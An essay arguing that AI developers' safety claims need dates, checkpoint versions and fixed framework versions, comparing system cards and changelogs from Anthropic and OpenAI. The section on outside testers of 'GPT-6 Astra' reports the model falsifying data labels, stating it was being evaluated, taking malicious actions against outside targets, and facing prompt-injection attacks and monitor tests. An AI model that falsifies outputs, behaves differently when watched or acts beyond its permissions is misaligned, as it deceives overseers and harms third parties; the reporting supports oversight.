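# Transparency of AI developers' conduct as a precondition for external oversight

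## The documents AI developers publish and the people who rely on them

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, publish several kinds of document about the safety of their models. The two most important are system cards and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework sets out the developer's standing rules for testing its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and for acting on the results. People outside the company depend on both because they can seldom see the training runs, the unreleased models or the raw test records. They therefore judge a developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release largely from what the developer has published.

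### Who reads them, and what for

Regulators have to decide whether a developer has met its legal duties. They can also use assessments of developers' safety frameworks to find gaps that call for new rules, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI that scored the frameworks of twelve developers.

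Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or examine its records. They decide whether their own findings support the developer's, and this depends largely on what they were able to test. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, in which an imaginary developer promises external evaluators its most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safety measures. An evaluator with access only to the public product is less able to confirm or dispute what the developer reports.

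Academic researchers must decide whether a finding about one version of a model, or one edition of a framework, still holds for the next. Journalists and watchdog groups decide which changes deserve public attention. The Midas Project, a non-profit, keeps a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, describes that log as the earlier effort closest to its own subject.

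Businesses have to decide whether to build on a model. Stelling and colleagues point out that a firm that offers its customers another company's model may inherit operational and liability risks. Investors similarly assess their own exposure.

### Model cards and system cards

The system card grew out of the model card, an older and much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Commercial models at the time came with little documentation, and systematic errors tended to surface only after people had encountered them. The paper gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.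 She later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections, which run from basic details and intended use, through the data and test results, to ethical considerations and caveats. Under the basic details, they asked for the model's date and version, and for an explanation of how that version differs from earlier ones. A reader could then check whether a model was the latest, attach a known bug to the right version and compare one model with another. They expected the cards to be read by policymakers, companies and people whom a model had affected, who might use a card to seek a remedy. They did not require a card to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

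Present-day system cards keep the idea and extend it to severe risks, though developers differ in how fully they complete them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports tests of the model's capabilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automating AI research. It also reports tests for high-stakes misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend and that could have grave consequences. A card may also rely on an earlier assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) compares the model with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, and reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall. Anthropic had already rated the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low, and a reader who wants the reasons for that rating has to look up the earlier assessment.

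The terms "model card" and "system card" are now almost interchangeable, even within one company. On 6 February 2026, Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" in one place in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), but four days later it wrote "the Opus 4.5 model card" in the same document's list of corrections.

### Safety frameworks

A system card covers one model, while a safety framework is supposed to govern a series of models, including ones that do not exist yet. Zhu describes a common structure in which the developer defines capability thresholds, commits to evaluations that establish whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what follows if it has. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

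Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has claimed to be the first major AI company to publish such a policy. It credited the original suggestion to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. A model would reach the third level if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs of autonomous self-replication. Anthropic then had to secure the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) against theft by most attackers, and could not deploy the model until expert testers had tried hard to draw catastrophic behaviour out of it and failed. If the company could not meet these requirements, it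 committed to pausing further scaling or delaying deployment. The policy also committed Anthropic to publishing model cards for significant new models, so the two kinds of document were already connected.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a table of four thresholds, one of which is AI systems that could fully replace Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. For each threshold, one column gives the company's own plans and another gives recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. The policy also requires periodic Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall level of risk from its models.

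Frameworks spread beyond a few companies after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More signatories joined in February 2025, according to the UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

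The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies that changed their approach would also "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". They would explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks of their models and the companies' adherence to the framework. These commitments were voluntary. In their 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues counted twelve developers with published frameworks.

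Developers' frameworks gained legal weight in 2025. Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. METR's template shows the effect on drafting. The November 2025 edition has a key that distinguishes passages derived from the European Code, from SB 53 and from neither. It also has a changelog heading, which the August edition lacked.

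### Changelogs and redlines

Developers revise both kinds of document after publication. A revision account is a developer's own published statement of what changed between two versions. It may be a blog post in ordinary prose, and sometimes the developer doesn't publish one.

A changelog is a dated list of revisions to a document. The entries in the changelog at the front of the Opus 4.6 system card vary widely in importance. On 6 February 2026 Anthropic standardised capitalisation in the footnotes. On 10 February it lowered a reported test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The same day, it changed its description of a promise about future models from "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", and explained that the new wording matched the original commitment.

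A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every textual change between two versions. Anthropic lists redlines on its policy page beside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its framework. By Anthropic's description, the revision for version 2.2, of May 2025, consisted of an amended footnote about which attackers the third-level security standard did not have to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it now excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The redline shows the exact change in wording. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic describes the edit and explains that the threats in question were more likely to come through misuse of the running model than through theft of its weights.

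Zhu notes that a redline shows every change but not which ones matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. A changelog can include that information, but the developer chooses what goes into it. Anthropic's page lists no redline for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, and the changelog entry refers readers to a separate explanation.

### What a user of the model actually meets

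The model needs some terms of its own. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step, and a checkpoint is one saved state of them. A developer can save many checkpoints over the course of training, test some and release one. (Anthropic has also used the word in an unrelated sense. In the October 2024 version of its policy, a "checkpoint" was a level of autonomous capability that prompted further testing.)

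Customers of a commercial AI service usually use a deployed configuration, which is the checkpoint plus everything the developer has put around it. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), filters that screen requests and answers, tools such as web search, and routing, which selects the model that handles each request.

In October 2024, Anthropic published fairly detailed, non-binding plans for the safeguards it would put around more dangerous models. Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise harmful content, would check prompts and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would run behind them, and a response team would deal with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic planned to update the classifiers regularly and to keep the ability to adjust the model's prompting if it could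 not patch a jailbreak at once. Vetted partners could receive adjusted safeguards.

Under a scheme like that, two customers using the same checkpoint on the same day could get different configurations. The service's behaviour could also change from week to week for a single customer while the weights stayed the same.

### Three things that change at different times

An outsider checking a safety claim is therefore dealing with a model, a document that describes it and the rules by which the developer judges it. Each can change without the others. Anthropic's output over two months in 2026 illustrates the timing. Each model's date comes from its system card.

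| Date | Model | Document | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | | | Version 3.3 of the policy takes effect, with a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | System card for Opus 4.8 | |
| 3 June | | Correction to the Opus 4.8 card | |
| 8 July | | | Version 3.4 takes effect, with a revised threshold for automated research |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | System card for Opus 5 | |

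On 3 June, Anthropic made a small correction to one section of the Opus 4.8 card, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which language models read and write. The entry records a correction to the description and mentions no change to the model. An update to a filter, by contrast, changes what users experience but need not lead to a new edition of the card.

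Version 3.4 of the policy also changed Anthropic's Risk Reports so that each one covers the company's models and activities as of a stated "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made the change because it had found it hard to include very recent developments at short notice.

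## Why a safety claim needs a date, a version and a fixed standard

Anthropic's Risk Reports have a coverage date, so readers know which moment the company is describing. Outsiders need several more details of this kind before they can hold a developer to a safety claim.

### An account, and a standard to judge it by

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than people usually do. An actor is accountable when it is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is a particular person or body such as a minister, court, audit office or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as having to explain itself in front of television cameras. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is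 only handing over information.

Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but an AI developer fits his role of actor well enough, with regulators, evaluators, customers and the press as its forums. His definition doesn't list a standard as a separate element, but a forum needs one to judge conduct. He observes that different forums apply different criteria, and calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed legal standards. In frontier AI, the most detailed standard is often the developer's own safety framework, so the developer writes the rules it is judged by and can rewrite them.

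Suppose a regulator reads a developer's framework in March and assesses a model release in June, using the text then on the developer's website. The release complies with the June text whether the developer kept to its March rule or broke it and rewrote it in May. The regulator can't tell which happened unless it knows about the edit, which is why Zhu argues that a standard open to unnoticed revision cannot bind anyone. Similarly, if a developer replaces the test results in a system card without noting the change, a critic who objected to the original results will appear to have misread the new ones.

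The standard has to stay fixed only during a single judgement. A developer that learns more as its models approach a threshold may conclude in good faith that the threshold was too strict, and it can change it. The forum needs to see the old and new thresholds and the date of the change to decide whether to accept the developer's reason.

### An invented claim, taken apart

In this invented example, a developer announces that its model is "below the danger threshold." According to its internal record, staff tested checkpoint 7 on 4 March with 200 troubleshooting problems from laboratory work with dangerous viruses. With filters off, web search on and one attempt at each problem, the model solved 62, or 31%. Version 2 of the company's safety framework sets the danger threshold at 50%.

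With that record in hand, an outsider could try to repeat the test, or could argue with it. Each omission takes something away.

If the announcement leaves out the checkpoint, outsiders cannot tell whether the company tested the model it released. The company may have kept training for two months after 4 March and released checkpoint 12, and the announcement would still be true of checkpoint 7. An independent evaluator who ran the same problems on the public model and got 54% would not know whether the company had made a measurement error or tested a different checkpoint.

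What the 31% score measures depends on whether the filters were on. With the filters off, it estimates what the weights can do, which matters if someone steals them or finds a jailbreak. With the filters on, it estimates what an ordinary user can extract, and a good filter could bring the score close to zero without removing any of the model's knowledge. A reader who doesn't know which setting the staff used can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge or that the filters blocked it.

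Without the test date, readers can't tell whether the company tested the model before or after releasing it. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done, and a release decision is hard to judge without knowing what the company knew at the time. The date also helps readers judge how outdated the result is. Weights that scored 31% in March might score higher on the same problems in September if people have since built better tools for the model to use.

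A safety claim also needs to name the version of the framework it relies on. Under version 2, the company compares the model's score of 31% with a threshold of 50%. If version 1, in force until February, had set the threshold at 30%, the same score would have exceeded it. Without the version number, a reader can't check whether the model is under the threshold only because the company raised it.

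The test gave the model one attempt per problem, and allowing more could change whether it crosses the threshold. If the model had an independent 31% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, a second attempt would raise the expected share solved to 1 − 0.69², or 52%, which is above the threshold. The true gain would be smaller, because real problems differ in difficulty and a model that fails once on a hard one will probably fail again. Someone who means harm can usually try more than once, but readers can raise this concern only if they know how many attempts the test allowed.

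The full record turns the announcement into what *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and argument to assess how likely it is to be true. The paper doesn't ask for mathematical proof, and it says the attainable certainty will vary from claim to claim. The record therefore doesn't establish that the model is safe, and a critic who has it may well conclude that the model is unsafe.

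Brundage and colleagues argued that developers had adopted ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to check whether developers followed them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer mainly because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, rather than its publicity about safety. They also expected verifiable claims to help developers, since a company that can check its rivals' conduct is under less pressure to compromise on safety to keep up.

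"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" asks for precise claims and the means to check them. It recommends work on third-party audits as an alternative to self-assessment, more computing power for academics who want to test industry's claims, and audit trails, which are records of the critical steps in developing and deploying a system. In the invented case, the audit trail is the record of 4 March. Without it, the company might be as unable as its critics to work out what the 31% referred to.

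### Why developers may not volunteer the details

If precise claims are more convincing, developers with good results should make them without being asked, and readers should be suspicious of developers who don't. Two economists proved a version of this idea in 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Customers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he states that a box contains at least six apples, customers conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Because customers always assume the lowest number his statement allows, the seller does best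 to disclose the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same thing for a salesman who holds data x about a product of unknown quality θ. He can always report x exactly, so he will choose a vaguer report r(x) only if it leads the buyer to expect at least as much quality. Therefore E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every possible x. The buyer understands the salesman's strategy, so the buyer's expectations are correct on average. Averaged over all the data the salesman might hold, both sides of the inequality equal the overall expected quality. If vague reporting raised expectations for some x, it would have to lower them for another, and in that case the salesman would have reported the data exactly. The two sides must therefore be equal for every x, so a vague report conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

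Economists call this result unravelling. Grossman wrote partly to find out whether laws that compel disclosure add anything to laws against lying. Unravelling would make disclosure laws largely redundant, but it depends on conditions that AI safety claims meet poorly.

Both proofs assume that the seller's statements cannot be false. Grossman justifies this by considering only facts that a third party can check at negligible cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check because "best" is too vague. The claim "Our model is below the danger threshold" is much more like the doctor's claim than a statement of a diamond's weight. The five details make it somewhat easier to check, but an outsider still needs access to the model to do so.

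The buyer must also know what the seller is holding back. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," and he acknowledges that this assumption is extreme. He suggests relaxing it by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer can't check, but he leaves that work to others.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether readers know which developers have run a test. Suppose half of all developers have run it, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest, and untested models would have scored the same on average. Readers can't tell who has run the test, so a silent developer may have a bad score or none. Let c be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. It must equal the average score of the silent group, so c = (0.5 + c × c/2) / (1 + c), or about 0.41. Every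 developer that scored below 0.41 stays silent, and even readers who reason perfectly treat the worst of them as if it had scored 0.41.

Unannounced changes to a document are even worse than missing information. Readers can at least notice that information is missing, but a framework that the developer has edited without a note looks like any other, so they have no reason to suspect a change.

In a second model in Milgrom's article, the salesman has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Readers of a long system card are in a similar position, except that they may not know how many tests the developer ran. In both economists' models, the sceptic is a customer who can respond to missing information by paying less, but many of the people at risk from a dangerous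 AI model will never buy anything from its developer.

Grossman offers a substitute for cases where quality is too costly to verify. A car buyer can't easily assess how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can replace a guarantee of quality. A similar warranty might work for ordinary software failures. But for the severe risks that safety frameworks address, the breakdown is the event everyone wants to avoid, and the damages could exceed what any company can pay.

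Developers with good results have some incentive to publish them in full, and it is probably strongest where several companies report the same test. The incentive to disclose is weakest for an edited threshold or a substituted checkpoint, because readers don't know to ask about it.

### Objections to more disclosure

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limitations of transparency as a way of governing algorithms. Ananny and Crawford's underlying objection is that advocates of transparency mistake seeing inside a system for understanding and controlling it. They point to image-recognition systems whose own engineers had complete access but could not find the source of racist errors. They argue that an algorithmic system includes people and institutions as well as code, and that an observer has to study how these interact.

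Much of this doesn't weaken the case for dates and versions. Someone can compare a test score with the rule in force that day without understanding how the model produces its answers. One of the ten limitations strengthens the case. Ananny and Crawford note that publishing an algorithm's code and all its data would still give only a snapshot of a changing system, and that an audit that ignores change over time misses the earlier versions and the reasons for changing them.

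A more damaging item on their list is burying what matters in volume, as when an organisation answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. A short list of details in a fixed place gives some protection against this. Zhu distinguishes between justifying a revision, which means explaining why the developer changed its framework, and enumerating it, which means listing what changed. A developer can publish pages of sincere justification without giving readers that list.

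Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency puts the work of oversight on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and act. That is often true, but publication can have an effect even when few readers act on it. Bovens describes how head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public after Dutch and British school inspectors put their reports online, even though there was little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained as a result. Publication alone has no effect on organisations that don't mind exposure, such as the data brokers Ananny and Crawford cite, so the remedy there has to be a sanction.

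Security is a more practical objection. Ananny and Crawford recount that Leonardo da Vinci kept the details of his submarine designs secret because he expected people to kill with them. A developer that published its virus-laboratory problems, or the prompts that drew out the best answers, would run a comparable risk and might also give competitors the results of expensive work.

A checkpoint's label, a test date and a framework's version number are of little use to an attacker, but a full description of the filters or the test method could be useful. The developer can still publish whether the filters were on, how many attempts the model had and what kind of problem it faced, and show the problems themselves only to evaluators who have agreed to keep them secret. Even this limited disclosure has a drawback, because dated checkpoints give rivals an idea of how fast a company is moving.

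Companies may also learn to complete the form without testing seriously. Zhu cites organisational research on "decoupling", in which an organisation maintains a formal structure for display while its real work goes on separately. A developer could publish all five details about a weak test, on time and in the right format, and a hurried regulator might accept them. Disclosure can't prevent that, but it makes the weakness visible, like the single attempt per problem in the invented example, and gives an auditor specific statements to compare with internal records. The risk is probably greater when companies describe their approach to safety in prose, which nobody can show to be false, than when they have to give a date.

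A harder problem is that disclosure can penalise candour. A developer that lists every weakening of its framework gives its critics a headline, while a rival that lists nothing may escape attention. In Grossman's market, everyone would assume the worst of the rival, but here readers often don't know that it changed anything. Zhu estimates that developers' own accounts leave 64% of material changes wholly or partly unannounced, so a company that listed everything would stand out.

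Requiring all developers to publish such a list would remove much of that penalty, because publishing it would no longer single out the frank ones. But the requirement would not protect frankness inside a company. Ananny and Crawford warn that full transparency can inhibit honest conversation, and engineers who expect their memos to become public will write less candidly. That is a reason to require publication only of results and rule changes, and to leave drafts and internal disagreements to confidential inspection.

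### Which kinds of oversight depend on publication

Transparency alone is not enough for any kind of oversight. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability but says it is not accountability itself, because no particular forum has to examine what an institution releases. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies must still align developers' incentives with the public interest.

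Whether transparency is necessary depends on who the overseer is. Any forum that judges a safety claim needs the five details, but some forums can get them in private. If the developer kept and dated its records, a court or regulator with the power to demand them can work from them confidentially, and may do better than the public could with a system card. An independent evaluator with confidential access can examine hazardous test problems, run the model without its filters and report whether the developer's result holds up. Bovens's definition allows for this because it requires the actor to explain itself to a specific forum, which can happen in private. A web page addressed to nobody in particular may not meet that requirement.

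Confidential access can therefore replace the publication of most of the evidence, but when an outside body announces that it has examined a developer's model and is satisfied, readers still need to know which checkpoint it examined, in what configuration, when, under which rules and by what method, just as they did for the developer's own verdict. Private access also doesn't ensure that a bad finding has consequences. Bovens points out that many audit offices can expose mismanagement but can't enforce a remedy, and rely on parliament to apply the pressure. An evaluator whose contract forbids it to publish or to inform a regulator can't call on an outside body in this way.

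Researchers, journalists, customers and the wider public usually have no private channel to the developer. Anyone with access to a released product can test it and report what it does without the developer's help. But these groups need transparency to oversee the developer's conduct. They can judge whether the developer tested the model it released, or kept to the rule it had announced, only from what the developer or a better-informed body makes public.

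The public also has to be able to judge the regulator. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to the voters. A regulator that accepts a developer's confidential account will eventually have to justify its decision to the next link in such a chain, and it can't do that if nobody else is allowed to know which model, test and version of the rules it considered.

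## What developers disclose about each model

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. OpenAI describes its safeguards and scoring methods fairly thoroughly but is vaguer about checkpoints and dates, which a safety claim also needs.

### Which model, with which safeguards

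Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The separate names help readers tell the two configurations' test results apart.

OpenAI uses the name Astra more loosely. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a "near-final, representative version". SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had pre-release checkpoints, including a "helpful-only" one meant to answer requests that the public model would refuse. Readers can tell from these descriptions what kind of checkpoint each group had, but not what OpenAI changed between the "near-final" version and the final one.

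The model that OpenAI uses for comparison can change too. OpenAI compares Astra mostly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch. Sol's scores in the two models' cards may therefore come from different versions of Sol.

OpenAI generally discloses which safeguards were active during its tests. It tested resistance to jailbreaks on the model without added safeguards, and behaviour towards users under 18 with the age protections on. It ran one set of tests both with and without a policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user. These tests used simulated office software, where a careless agent could make an unauthorised purchase or leak data. Without the policy, the new model, Astra, caused a bad outcome in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. With the policy, which users get by default,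 the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra's lead over Sol was therefore about 15 percentage points without the policy and 5 with it. If OpenAI had published only the results without the policy, readers could have overestimated Astra's advantage under the default settings.

### Who tested Astra, and when

Four outside groups contributed findings on alignment, security or biology, and the security firm Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills.

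| Outside tester | What it worked with | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | A checkpoint with safeguards on, and 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads | An estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, against 27.0% for Sol |
| Apollo Research | A near-final version for three days, with its written reasoning visible for two | Falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol |
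| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Simulated hacking challenges with internet access apparently left on by accident | Malicious acts against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled out the internet |
| SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, and two safeguarded configurations | Its highest scores so far on two virology tests |

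OpenAI published the testers' reservations along with their results. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, given this high level of awareness and the short time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK institute said it couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors would catch misbehaviour by Astra when it acted as an agent.

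OpenAI mostly discloses the order of events rather than their dates. It says that it developed its alignment tests before launch and built several of them after training had finished, so the model can't have trained on those. But readers can't match a result to a particular week of the summer, when OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards.

### How the scoring rule affects the conclusion

OpenAI concluded that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It also concluded that Astra reaches the lower High level for biological and chemical risks, but not for AI self-improvement. For the biological threshold, OpenAI cites "our current Preparedness Framework", which will refer to a different text once the company revises the framework.

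The biological finding depends partly on how OpenAI counts refusals. One of its four tests for the High level has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and the warning line is an expert score of 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%, and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as successes to get an upper bound, which raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score in its own tests. Its rule would give Astra 38 out of 44 here, or 86%.

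Astra is above the threshold under two of these rules and below it under the third. OpenAI published both the raw and the adjusted score, so readers can see the effect of the adjustment. With the adjustment, Astra scored above the thresholds for three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat it as High.

### What an outsider could repeat

Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers to clinicians' questions, is among the easier results to check. OpenAI gives the raw score (68.2), the average length of an answer (3,185 characters) and the penalty for length (1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000). The penalty takes off about 3.5 points, leaving the reported 64.7. Anyone with access to Astra could run the questions and compare their results with OpenAI's.

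Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for better alignment. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, and used a monitoring model to flag bad behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The tasks and the monitor are internal, so outsiders cannot reproduce these counts. They also cannot reproduce the tests of Critical biological capability, which use unpublished laboratory data, and they have no access to the helpful-only model.

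Keeping a test secret can serve a scientific purpose, since a model may have seen a public test's answers during training. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. OpenAI suspects that the result is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a private version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. This version guards better against recalled answers but is harder for outsiders to repeat. Even on the public test, an outsider with an ordinary account would run into the cyber safeguards that OpenAI put around the released model.

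### Edits after publication

By the end of September OpenAI had added six dated entries to the Astra card's change log. On 9 September it expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, so people who read the card on launch day saw a less guarded account. The same day it removed a chart from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded, "to reduce confusion", and added examples. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The other two entries, dated 22 and 29 September, record appendices about other products.

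The entries are dated and include explanations, which is better than disclosing nothing, but the HealthBench entry omits the old scores. A researcher who had repeated the test in early September and got a different result would learn from the log that OpenAI had made a mistake, but not whether the mistake accounted for the difference.

Anthropic's changelogs are shorter and in this respect more useful, because they often print the old wording or number beside the new one, as with the promise about "all future models" in the Claude Opus 4.6 card. Older copies of that card have stayed online. The earliest opens without a changelog, a second has entries up to 10 February 2026, and a third adds an entry dated 17 February for a changed score. An outsider who finds all three can compare them line by line without relying on the changelog. But every copy has the same date on its cover, "February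 2026", so a citation that gives only the title and date could refer to any of them.

### Proposals for versioned cards

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card, a running record of an AI system's security and safety over its lifetime. The card would list security flaws by their CVE identifiers, the permanent public numbers already used for known software flaws. Safety problems would get similar identifiers, so that a developer could state precisely which problem it had fixed.

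A structured record has the greatest advantage over a prose changelog when it is machine-readable. If each test result had its own field for the checkpoint, the date, the safeguards, the framework version and the score, a watchdog could automatically compare each new card with the previous one and would see a changed threshold even if the developer didn't announce it. The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 already included a date and a version. A structured record would add them for each claim, which matters for a document like the Astra card, where different sections describe different checkpoints. The comparison would still depend on someone outside the company keeping the old copies.

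Standards for reporting the tests themselves are more developed in biology and chemistry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025), drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, sets out what developers should report about tests of dangerous capabilities. This includes what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. The paper also provides a three-page reporting template. OpenAI's account of its virology test comes close to this level of detail. It gives the number of questions (322), the number of experts who sat the test for comparison (36), their average score (22.1%) and the threshold the model had to cross (31%).

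### Late and missing cards

A system card can inform the debate about a release only if the developer publishes it by the time of the release. In early 2025, cards often came late or not at all. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February, when it extended the tool to cheaper subscriptions. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wouldn't publish one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

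Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and, as reported, did not publish a model card until 16 April, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The card was early by that rule but late for anyone who had been using the model since March, and calling the release experimental did not change what the model could do. Both companies relied on categories that they defined themselves.

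Practice has improved, at least at the companies that get the most scrutiny. OpenAI published its card for Astra on release day, and Anthropic presents the tests in its Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards as pre-deployment evaluations. California law has since made publication at release mandatory for new frontier models. OpenAI also now documents some products in appendices to an existing card, as it did for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and an agent product called dots in the Astra card. That is more than GPT-4.1 got, although readers looking for information about Luna have to know to check the Astra card.

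Cards also differ in depth. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. One reader's impression is weak evidence about a whole industry, and researchers have tried to compare developers more systematically.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main model and the business around it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition, which still appears to be the latest. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released that edition on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The paper is dated 2026 in *Transactions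 on Machine Learning Research*, but it describes the same edition.

The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power, energy and cost. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, from usage statistics to whistleblower protection. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to make an initial response, and the exchanges that followed raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

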